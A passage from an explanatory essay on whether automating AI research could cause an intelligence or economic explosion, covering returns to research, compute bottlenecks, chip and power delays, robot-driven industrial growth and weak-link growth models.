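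That correction also assumes that competitive markets make each input's share of spending reflect what it contributes. The two-thirds share comes from budgets in which people are paid salaries, and very cheap AI researchers might find ways of working that need fewer large experiments. But if research cannot keep growing without more compute, no value of r would produce an explosion.

Ho and Whitfill also doubt the equation itself. Economists fitted it to economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but people now apply it to inputs that grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. It doesn't limit how much research can happen in parallel, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

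The equation also counts copies of an AI, whereas most people picture AIs becoming smarter. An unlimited number of copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would contribute almost nothing to research. Accounting for intelligence could raise the estimate of r, because doubling intelligence may be worth far more than doubling staff, or lower it, because intelligence has probably grown much more slowly than efficiency.

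### Several feedback loops at once

An r below 1 for software does not refute the intelligence-explosion argument if AI also improves other inputs to research. For example, AI systems could design better chips, which would run more AI researchers.

If AI does all the research on both software and chips, the AI workforce grows at the sum of their two rates of improvement. In steady growth, each rate equals its own r times the growth rate of the workforce. If the two values of r add up to more than 1, no steady rate can satisfy both conditions, and growth accelerates. With an r of 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips, progress in either one alone would slow down, but together they would accelerate because their r values add up to 1.2.

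*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress in one field speeds up others and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes super-exponential if these two kinds of feedback together are stronger than the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors led to a mathematical singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this as long as the automation of further tasks advanced fast enough.

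The result depends heavily on that last condition and on the choice of trends. The study shows that modest automation elsewhere could tip the balance, though not that r is high. This makes an estimate of software r slightly below 1 much less reassuring than it first appears.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, assuming AI research is already automated. It gives better chip technology about 65% and the production of more chips about 80%. These are rough judgements, and the two loops with better odds also depend on factories and equipment, which take longer to change than code.

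### The record of falling research productivity

The sceptics' best-known evidence comes from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* One of its cases was Moore's law. According to Thorstad, the study found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Transistor counts kept doubling only because companies put far more labour and money into each doubling.

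Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easiest fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. Other fields show the same pattern. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet the growth of crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad thinks AI researchers cannot escape this, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who is looking for them.

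This is good evidence that β is above zero, meaning that ideas become harder to find. It is weaker evidence that r is below 1, and the semiconductor figures suggest the opposite. Chips improved by about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, at one doubling every two years, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. The ratio of the two gives an r of about 5.

The same arithmetic affects Thorstad's reply to Bostrom, whose model of hyperbolic growth assumes that recalcitrance falls as a system improves. Bostrom supported this assumption by imagining a system whose capacity had doubled every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, broadly in line with Moore's law and software advances. Thorstad rightly objects that effort was not constant, and concludes that hardware recalcitrance has been rising.

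That conclusion holds for the effort needed per doubling. But Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for a fixed unit of improvement, and a doubling in 2014 added far more transistors than one in 1971. Between those years, capacity grew about three millionfold while effort grew eighteenfold, so the effort per added unit fell by a factor of more than 150,000. For hardware alone, Bostrom's assumption fits the historical record much better than Thorstad allows.

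The case against Bostrom depends on a separate objection from Thorstad, that transistor counts do not measure intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in compute had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling.

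How much this proves depends partly on the scale, as it does with chess ratings. The objection also matters less for an argument about the number of copies. If software comes to need half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many copies, whether or not each copy becomes more intelligent. The objection applies when each added copy contributes less to research than the one before. If useful research effort rose only with the square root of A, the threshold for r would be 2 instead of 1. If it rose only with the logarithm of A, no positive β would allow even exponential growth for long.

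### Who has to prove what

Besides rising difficulty and the weak link between compute and intelligence, Thorstad gives three more reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion: extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, a single bottleneck can slow a whole process, and physical limits such as energy and the size of atoms eventually limit growth. None of the five makes an intelligence explosion impossible. Thorstad argues that together they make it improbable enough that advocates need a strong argument, and that Chalmers and Bostrom do not supply one.

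Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis was the gap between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad objects that this comparison comes from a single moment at the start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. It also conflates intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer, and the machines he designed arguably could not design anything.

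Bostrom gave more detailed reasons why recalcitrance might fall. Some are plausible but modest. For instance, engineers would probably improve the first working simulation of a human brain quickly, and a system might learn a lot by reading the entire Library of Congress. But Thorstad sees no reason to think that either would make a system superintelligent, since humanity already has the library. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever software insight could produce superintelligence in one leap, which Thorstad regards as restating the hope it is meant to support.

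Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who used to run Epoch AI, gave the main reply to the diminishing-returns objection in a 2023 review of the case for explosive economic growth. They argue that growth can be hyperbolic even when ideas get much harder to find, provided that AI can do most useful work and society can turn its output into more AI workers. In the idea-production equation with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, a team of fixed size would see its percentage growth halve with every fourfold gain in technology, but the process still reaches infinity because the team keeps growing.

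Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns alone are not decisive, because anyone can assume enough growth in the inputs to offset them. But an advocate still has to show that this growth will happen, and diminishing returns are only one of the five reasons. Thorstad also distinguishes accelerated growth from accelerating growth. An economy that moves to ten times today's growth rate and stays there has accelerated, but its growth is still exponential, and the singularity hypothesis requires more than that.

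Both sides reason correctly, so the disagreement comes down to evidence about the inputs. Thorstad's demand for a sustained trend is the more useful part of the sceptical case here, and advocates can partly meet it. Image recognition software doubled in efficiency about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. That is about thirteen doublings, and a thousandfold rise takes only ten. But the human researchers had rapidly growing compute throughout that decade, so their record is an imperfect guide to what an AI workforce could do without more chips every year.

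Some of the people who measured r have not drawn the same conclusion as Forethought. Besiroglu's estimates supplied much of the data for the Forethought studies, but in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 interview with Patel, he and Erdil did not find an intelligence explosion plausible. They did not expect AI able to replace human workers generally until 2045 or later, although they thought the economy might eventually double every year or two.

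Erdil has since moved towards the other side, giving a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 in Patel's November 2026 debate. That is closer to Forethought's 50% than it looks, because Forethought's estimate is conditional on AI research already being automated, while Erdil's also includes the chance of that happening within about two years. Someone who put that chance at 40% and accepted Forethought's 50% would arrive at 20%.

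### What evidence would move r

Automation at AI labs is giving researchers new data, but they can infer little about r from a single speed-up. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this could simply reflect a larger effective workforce. To see the effect of rising difficulty, researchers would need to observe whether the faster pace lasts without ever larger additions of effort.

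A laboratory could track this by recording both its research effort and its software efficiency. Suppose effort, counting people, AI systems and compute, doubles every twelve months. At a steady pace, r is 1.5 if efficiency doubles every eight months and 0.8 if it doubles every fifteen. Effort is now harder to measure than efficiency, because nobody knows how many extra researchers the AI systems are worth, and employees' guesses vary widely. Eth and Davidson want companies to measure software progress continuously and disclose it to trusted outsiders, partly so that someone notices an acceleration early.

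Ho and Whitfill think researchers would learn little from further statistical analysis of old data and more from experiments. Their most direct proposal is to randomly assign compute budgets to groups of researchers and see how much each group discovers. If groups with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many improvements, the threefold cut to r would be too large. If they found very few, the case for an explosion on fixed hardware would be much weaker.

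Another experiment would check whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, AI researchers could do most of their exploring with little compute. A third experiment would separate the gains due to better algorithms from those due to better data. Ho and Whitfill say that if data accounts for a large share, a software intelligence explosion could be less likely.

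These experiments would not fix the equation's other weaknesses, and the most informative ones are expensive. Testing whether an improvement holds up at the scale of the best models requires training a model of that size, and very few organisations have enough compute to do so.

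## Physical limits: chips, electricity, experiments and time

An intelligence explosion would need chips, and chips need factories, electricity and time. These needs could limit how far progress goes (a ceiling) or how fast it goes (a brake). Sceptics who appeal to "physical limits" sometimes mean one and sometimes the other, and the evidence for brakes is much stronger than the evidence for a low ceiling.

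### How high the ceiling is

The best-understood ceiling concerns the energy that computing uses. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release heat. A stored bit can be 0 or 1. Erasing it sets it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. The second law of thermodynamics does not let total disorder fall, so the disorder that the bit loses has to go into its surroundings as heat. The least possible amount is

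E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the bound is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, draws up to 700 watts and does about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation. If each operation erases 32 bits, Landauer's minimum is about 9 × 10^-20 joules, so the chip uses nearly eight million times the theoretical minimum. Closing that gap would take about 23 doublings of efficiency, and newer chips have already achieved one or two of them.

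Real circuits need more than the minimum energy to switch quickly and reliably. Even if they needed a hundred times the minimum, about 16 doublings of efficiency would remain, or over thirty years of progress at one doubling every two years. The bound also falls with temperature, and a computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid it.

Companies can also build more chips and write better software. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), estimated that all these improvements together could raise effective compute by 20 to 30 factors of ten before reaching physical limits. Effective compute is processing power multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. Proponents therefore think these limits are too distant to support the sceptics' case, since an explosion that covered only a quarter of those factors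 of ten would still raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold.

Ord warns that progress could level off well before reaching physical limits, at a point nobody has calculated. Growth beyond the solar system would be slow because the Sun is the only star here and the others are light years apart. Landauer's bound therefore refutes the claim that physics forbids superintelligence, but it gives little indication of when today's methods will stop producing gains.

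### How long each step takes

Physical limits are easier to observe, because companies run into them every year. Training is the shortest of the long delays. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that large training runs can take three months or more. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A developer can avoid part of the delay by shortening the runs or by repeatedly improving a model it has already trained, but Chan and colleagues do not know how far either approach can go.

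Engineers usually work on a leading AI chip for several years before it goes on sale. Companies release new ones more often only because several teams work on different chips at once. AI could shorten the design work, but the factory would still need months to make the first samples, and engineers would then have to test them.

Factories take even longer. In 2026 analysts asked C. C. Wei, chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, about Elon Musk's chip-making plans. Wei replied that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, and that there are "no shortcuts", SemiWiki reported. His estimate adds up to three to five years.

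More spending does not seem to speed up chip production much. TSMC planned to raise its capital spending from about $40 billion in 2025 to between $52 billion and $56 billion in 2026. Even so, its new factories in Taiwan and Arizona were due to start volume production in 2027 and the one in Japan in 2028, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. TSMC expands faster by converting older production lines, but it can convert each line only once.

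Electricity can take longer to obtain than chips. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up*, a yearly survey of American power projects waiting to join the grid, found that the median project completed in 2025 had taken over five years from its first request to the start of operation. The 2025 edition put the median for projects built between 2000 and 2007 at under two years. The American Public Power Association reported that getting a signed connection agreement alone took well over three years. These figures cover only the regions that publish data, and they describe power plants, which a data centre may not have to wait for.

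*The AI boom is about to meet America's old-fashioned infrastructure bust* (Washington Examiner, June 2026) reported that 30% to 50% of the data centres due to open in 2026 had stalled, and that a grid connection took years in many regions. Important electrical equipment takes 18 to 36 months to arrive, according to CURT (2025), an association of companies that commission construction. Some developers generate power on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection, but they then have to wait for generators.

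Of these delays, only training would slow an explosion that ran entirely on chips already installed, which is why so much of the debate concerns software. If a laboratory of AI researchers could keep improving its models on the chips it had, new factories and power stations would hardly matter until the explosion was over.

### Can researchers replace compute with thought?

AI research uses both thinking and experiments, and experiments use compute. Extra researchers might save compute by designing tests more carefully, stopping hopeless ones early or learning from smaller ones. Economists call labour and compute substitutes if these savings can make up for a shortage of compute, and complements if researchers still have to run the large experiments.

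Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. A standard formula turns this into research effort F, where K is compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks to zero as L grows without limit, and F approaches a maximum of γ^(1/ρ) × K. If γ is one half and today's inputs both count as 1, that maximum is 2^(−1/ρ) times today's effort, however many researchers there are.

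| σ | ρ | Fastest possible research with today's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times today's pace |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | 0 or more | No limit |

Researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up software progress only about sixfold, and the rising difficulty of finding ideas would then slow it down again.

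Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, economists at MIT and Yale, put F into the idea-production equation, so that dA/dt = θA^(1−β)F^λ, where θ is a constant. They then worked out what an explosion on fixed hardware would require:

- If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β. This is the familiar condition that returns to research r exceed 1.
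- If σ is exactly 1, (1 − γ)λ must exceed β. This is the case in which compute's two-thirds share cuts r to a third.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. A fixed team of human researchers would then also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

To estimate σ, they collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They examined how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The estimate was 2.58 (standard error 0.34). At that value, compute and researchers are strong substitutes and an explosion remains possible.

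As leading models grow, useful experiments may have to grow too, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated their estimate with one change, replacing compute with the number of such near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The theory does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing unless they also get more experiments.

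In this invented example, the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same. Companies respond by using a hundred times as much compute per researcher, and their largest training runs grow a hundredfold.

| What researchers need | Change in its price | Change in amount per researcher | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Ten times cheaper | A hundred times more | 2 |
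| Near-frontier experiments | Ten times dearer | None | 0 |

If the price of compute falls tenfold and its use rises a hundredfold, σ is 2, because 100 is 10 squared. A near-frontier experiment now uses a hundred times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much. Companies still run as many of these experiments per researcher as before, which suggests that they cannot do without them.

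The data behind both estimates are limited. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments fixed while their price rises, which is the pattern that produces a σ near zero. They admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

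The first estimate is less stable than it looks. It stayed between 1.5 and 2.8 in most of their checks, but fell to 0.89, just below the threshold for an explosion, when they calculated the price of compute differently. They also note that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely.

Davidson had argued against the near-frontier measure a few months earlier, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Over the previous ten years, training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If such experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it had not. He added that more efficient software would reduce the compute each experiment needed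 during an explosion.

This is a good reply, but Davidson and Eth had already accepted that past researchers found some improvements only because their compute kept growing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that help more as training runs get bigger.

Davidson also objects to using estimates of σ from studies of factories. In those studies the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an explosion would raise it by many factors of ten. They measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one. He also finds a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible, given how much unlimited expert attention could improve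 each step of the work.

Davidson concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, and that a shortage of compute would matter mainly late in an explosion. By the formula, a thousand times today's research labour with the same chips would make research about 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if it is 0. With 100,000 times the labour, research would be about 20 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 316 times as fast if it is 0. Davidson calls the early difference small, but a threefold difference in speed would matter a lot to anyone trying to prepare. He puts the chance of a hundred-thousandfold rise in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware, at 10% to 40%.

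Work published in 2026 has not settled the matter. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, call the evidence on compute mixed and agree that no software explosion is possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes compute used to run experiments, run AI researchers and train new models, and finds that a shortage of any of the three could weaken the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour but leaves experimental compute to later research, so its results hold only if experiments are not the bottleneck.

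*MLS-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI agents can make good use of scarce compute. Agents worked on five problems in the first stage of training language models. Under the standard rules, an agent could do three full training runs of a model with 345 million weights. In a new version, it could use the compute from two of those runs however it liked, such as for many small experiments. Although this gave the agents strictly more choice, their results generally got worse. They chose uninformative experiments and drew poor conclusions about what would work at larger scale.

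The result counts against the idea that AI researchers could already use judgement in place of chips. It is a weak guide to future systems, because it comes from small models and agents available in May, and because choosing experiments is a skill that developers can train. But it is a rare measurement of the ability on which a software explosion depends.

### Three feedback loops

A shortage of compute would matter less if AI systems could also produce more of it. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops with very different delays.

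| Loop | What the AI systems do | What sets its pace |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve algorithms, training data and code | Minutes or days for small changes, three months or more for a large training run |
| Chip technology | Design better chips and the machines that make them | Months to years for a chip, possibly decades for a new kind of chip-making machine |
| Chip production | Run the chip supply chain and build more factories | Three to five years for a factory, plus the wait for power |

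Ord gives the widest range of times. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the program around a model that manages its tools and memory, in seconds. Finding a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the smallest features on today's chips, could take decades. But he expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. For example, a system that keeps rewriting its scaffold around the same model will soon have few improvements left to make.

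The chip-technology loop is faster within existing factories, because a better design for a current manufacturing process can go into production without building a new factory. A new process needs new machines, which take longer to develop than the chips.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three possible intelligence explosions. In the first, only software improves. The second adds improvements in chip technology, and the third and largest also adds chip production, so that the whole supply chain feeds back into itself. They think explosions that include hardware would start more gradually but could become very fast.

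The returns from different feedback loops add up, but the slow loops, such as building factories, would take effect too late to sustain a burst of software progress. If such a burst began in 2030 and stalled within a year for lack of ideas, factories started at the same time would reach full output between 2033 and 2035. Progress would jump, pause for some years and then rise again, unless companies had started building well before the burst. They have been building very quickly since 2023, which would shorten the pause.

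### Robots that build robots

Hardware could grow much faster if machines did all the physical work. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman imagines people making the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, after which the robots dig the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories needed to build more robots, chip plants and data centres.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if robots and chips replaced every worker. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He applied John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it puts all its output back into production. He calculated that output would double about once a year, or in well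 under two years after allowing for construction delays.

On this account, today's rich economies grow far more slowly because they cannot manufacture workers. Americans consume about four-fifths of what the country produces, and if they invested more, nobody would be available to staff the extra factories. A $30,000 robot that replaced a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. An economy that consumed half its output would still double every 20 months. The argument assumes no new technology beyond AI that can do human work.

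In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse think the robot population could double in months. They compare the robots with living things, which build copies of themselves from raw materials. Some duckweeds double their mass in under two days, and one bacterium, *Vibrio natriegens*, doubles in under ten minutes. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that such cases show fast physical doubling is possible, but calls the comparison weak evidence about AI. A bacterium's food is already dissolved around it, whereas a robot factory needs purified silicon, copper and several hundred other materials.

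One objection is that mines, buildings and permits set the pace. Exploring a new deposit and studying whether it would be profitable usually takes over a decade before construction starts. According to an opinion piece on Fox News, permits for critical-mineral mines in the United States take seven to ten years. Opponents of the Resolution Copper mine in Arizona fought it in court for more than two decades before the government completed the land exchange the mine needed in March 2026.

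Long construction times slow this kind of growth less than one might expect. Suppose a mine takes three years to build and mining output is to double every year. Output in three years must be eight times today's, so for every mine now operating, builders must already be working on seven more. That is a huge commitment, but it is arithmetically possible. The delay makes fast growth more expensive, and an economy that has not started building must wait three years for its first new mine.

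Binder's main answer on minerals is that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would barely slow growth. This shows that mining takes few resources, but not that it can start promptly, and a factory without copper sits idle however little the copper would have cost. He expects only oil to run short, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one.

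Governments could speed up permits, and Binder doubts that restrictions would last, because factories would leave a state that banned the robots for another state, and a country that banned them would soon have a far smaller industrial base than its rivals. In an interview for Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, he defended roughly yearly doubling even under heavy regulation. The American power queue is evidence against his view. Connection times have more than doubled since the early 2000s, although both parties say they want more electricity for AI and the buyers have hundreds of billions of dollars to spend.

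Binder expects growth in the first years to be much slower than the headline figure, because today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. He calculates that total output would take several years to double, and that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Such an industrial expansion would be faster than any in history, but governments would have years of warning.

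### Experiments that nobody can hurry

Some physical delays come from natural processes rather than construction. Crops take a season to grow, and a study of whether a drug prevents relapse for two years has to last two years. New drugs commonly spend more than five years in human trials. If one candidate drug in ten works, each trial takes two years and researchers test one candidate at a time, they will need twenty years on average to find a success. Perfect judgment about which drug to test would cut this to two years, but greater intelligence could not shorten the trial itself.

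Luuk built this floor into the simulations that produced the tenfold cap on a cleverer researcher's advantage. A test took one unit of time in the digital version and a hundred in the physical one. Even a researcher who always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units in the physical version, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. The gap mostly follows from the assumed test times, but it shows that a researcher can be far faster than a rival and still take a long time.

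AI research is mostly digital, as Luuk acknowledges, so this limit would do little to stop AI systems from improving their own software. It applies to what they could do afterwards in medicine, materials and engineering. Researchers can run more tests in parallel, and simulation can replace some tests where scientists already understand the physics well. But it cannot replace an experiment meant to discover something nobody knows how to simulate.

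Few people have tried to estimate how long particular technologies would take to develop, which is a separate question from how clever AI systems become. Epoch AI quotes the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects a population of superhuman AI agents to develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI's researchers found only one public attempt to work out such a case in detail, Binder's design for a minimal solar-power industry that robots could double in weeks. They want others to pick a technology, state what the AI systems can do and estimate the time and resources needed.

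Epoch AI also offers a precedent for such calculations. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that a rocket burning liquid fuel could go fast enough to travel in space. The first rocket reached space 41 years later.

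## Would economic growth explode too?

An intelligence explosion would change what machines can do, which is different from an explosion in how much the world produces. Economists usually measure production by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the finished goods and services an economy produces in a year. Economists who study AI commonly call growth explosive if world output rises by more than 30% a year. At 30%, output doubles in a little over two and a half years, compared with more than twenty years at the recent rate of about 3%.

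An intelligence explosion could happen without an economic one, and vice versa. AI systems could become far better at research than people while regulations, old habits and a shortage of robots left most workplaces much as they were. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was a landmark in mathematics, but it has added almost nothing to GDP. On the other hand, Binder's estimate that output could double about once a year assumes robots and AI that match ordinary workers, but no superintelligence. Although Thorstad thinks the case for an intelligence explosion fails, he considers the weaker economic claims contentious but worth serious consideration.

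### Growth has sped up before

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer studied growth over the past million years. According to Ord's summary, the growth rate was roughly proportional to the population at the time. Kremer's explanation was that more people have more ideas, and that before modern times better technology mostly supported more people instead of making each person richer.

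If technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population, and population keeps pace with technology, both follow the same kind of hyperbola that von Foerster fitted, with p equal to 2.

Kremer also found a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from one another. By about 1500 the larger regions had denser populations and more advanced technology, as one would expect if more people produce more ideas. But the comparison covers only a handful of places, which differed in many other ways.

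The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, because extra output no longer produced extra people. AI could restore the loop, since a society can spend its output on chips and robots that do people's work. Most modern arguments for explosive growth depend on this possibility.

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson, Vinge's sceptical opponent in the 1998 debate, described the same history as a few eras of steady exponential growth with fairly abrupt changes between them, rather than as Kremer's single accelerating curve.

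| Mode | Approximate doubling time of the world economy | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | – |
| Farming | 900 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times |

Another speed-up of 60 to 250 times would cut the doubling time to between three months and three weeks. Hanson also expected a new growth mode to double output in weeks rather than years, but he thought the record supported this only weakly, because it contains just two transitions and the figures for the distant past are largely guesswork. When he modelled machine intelligence directly a year later, growth rose from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computing improves, which was about 40% a year at the time. At that rate output doubles every two years, which is explosive but far slower than the extrapolation.

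### The task that resists automation

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 working paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones, models the standard objection to explosive growth. It treats AI as the latest form of automation, which began more than 200 years ago. The model includes an effect named after the economist William Baumol, in which spending shifts towards the things that still need people as machines make other things cheap. Televisions, for example, have become cheap, while child care has become more expensive.

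Suppose an economy needs two tasks, one done by machines and one by people, and that the elasticity of substitution σ between them is one half, so more of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of the other. If machines produce X and people produce Z, total output is 2/(1/X + 1/Z). Suppose both start at 1, and machine output doubles every year while human output stays at 1.

| Year | Machine task | Total output | Growth over the year | Share of spending on the human task |
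|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.60 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.78 | 11% | 89% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.88 | 6% | 94% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.00 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Growth is explosive for one year and has almost stopped by the tenth, although the machines never slow down. Output can't exceed 2. If people had once done both tasks, and everyone replaced by machines moved to the remaining one, output would still be limited, but to 4.

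In the full model of Aghion and his co-authors, automation keeps spreading to new tasks, so growth can continue at a steady rate even when machines do nearly everything. In research too, a few steps that are hard to automate can prevent an explosion of ideas. Growth explodes only if AI takes over all the essential tasks, or takes them over fast enough. FAI's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a sceptical essay, quotes Charles Jones's view that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

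The essay raises a minor but good objection to the word "essential". Machines can already pour coffee, yet a barista in Washington earned $17.47 an hour before tips, because richer customers will pay for a person. On this view, some work might stay human because people prefer it that way.

### How much the weak links matter

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, have tried to put numbers on the effect. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". If machines became infinitely good at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

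(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. With σ at one half, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that infinitely productive AI does half of all paid work, which would cover a third of GDP.

| σ | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
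| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Their preferred value of σ is 0.3, at which unlimited cognitive labour adds less than a fifth to GDP. That figure is much too low as a forecast, because the formula leaves out new inventions and any other work the replaced workers might do. It's better read as a warning against judging the economic gain by how impressive the AI is.

Their full model does include inventions, and machines can take over research as well as production. To calibrate it, they estimated how much automation had driven past growth. If machines had stopped taking over new tasks in 1950, they found, American businesses would have lost at least 87% of their later productivity growth, even with existing machines still improving. The estimate depends on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks machines had taken over in which year, a measurement that Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic. If automation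 was really half as fast, the measured gap between how quickly machines and people improve almost disappears.

They then ran the model forward twice. In the first run, machines improve at the rate they have across private business, and growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

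In the slow run, Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions about the distant future: machines eventually do every task, 3% of tasks always need people, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three futures are indistinguishable for 75 years, although one ends in an explosion and another in near-stagnation.

The results depend on a low σ and on people improving at just 0.5% a year at the tasks they keep, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies to a version of their work whose fastest scenario reached 13% growth by 2040. It predicts at least 30% by then, mainly because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

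Because of weak links, AI might also become more dangerous before it makes people much richer. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that breaking one link can disable a whole chain. An AI that is superhuman only at software could add little to GDP yet cause enormous damage by helping someone hack the financial system.

### Nordhaus's tests

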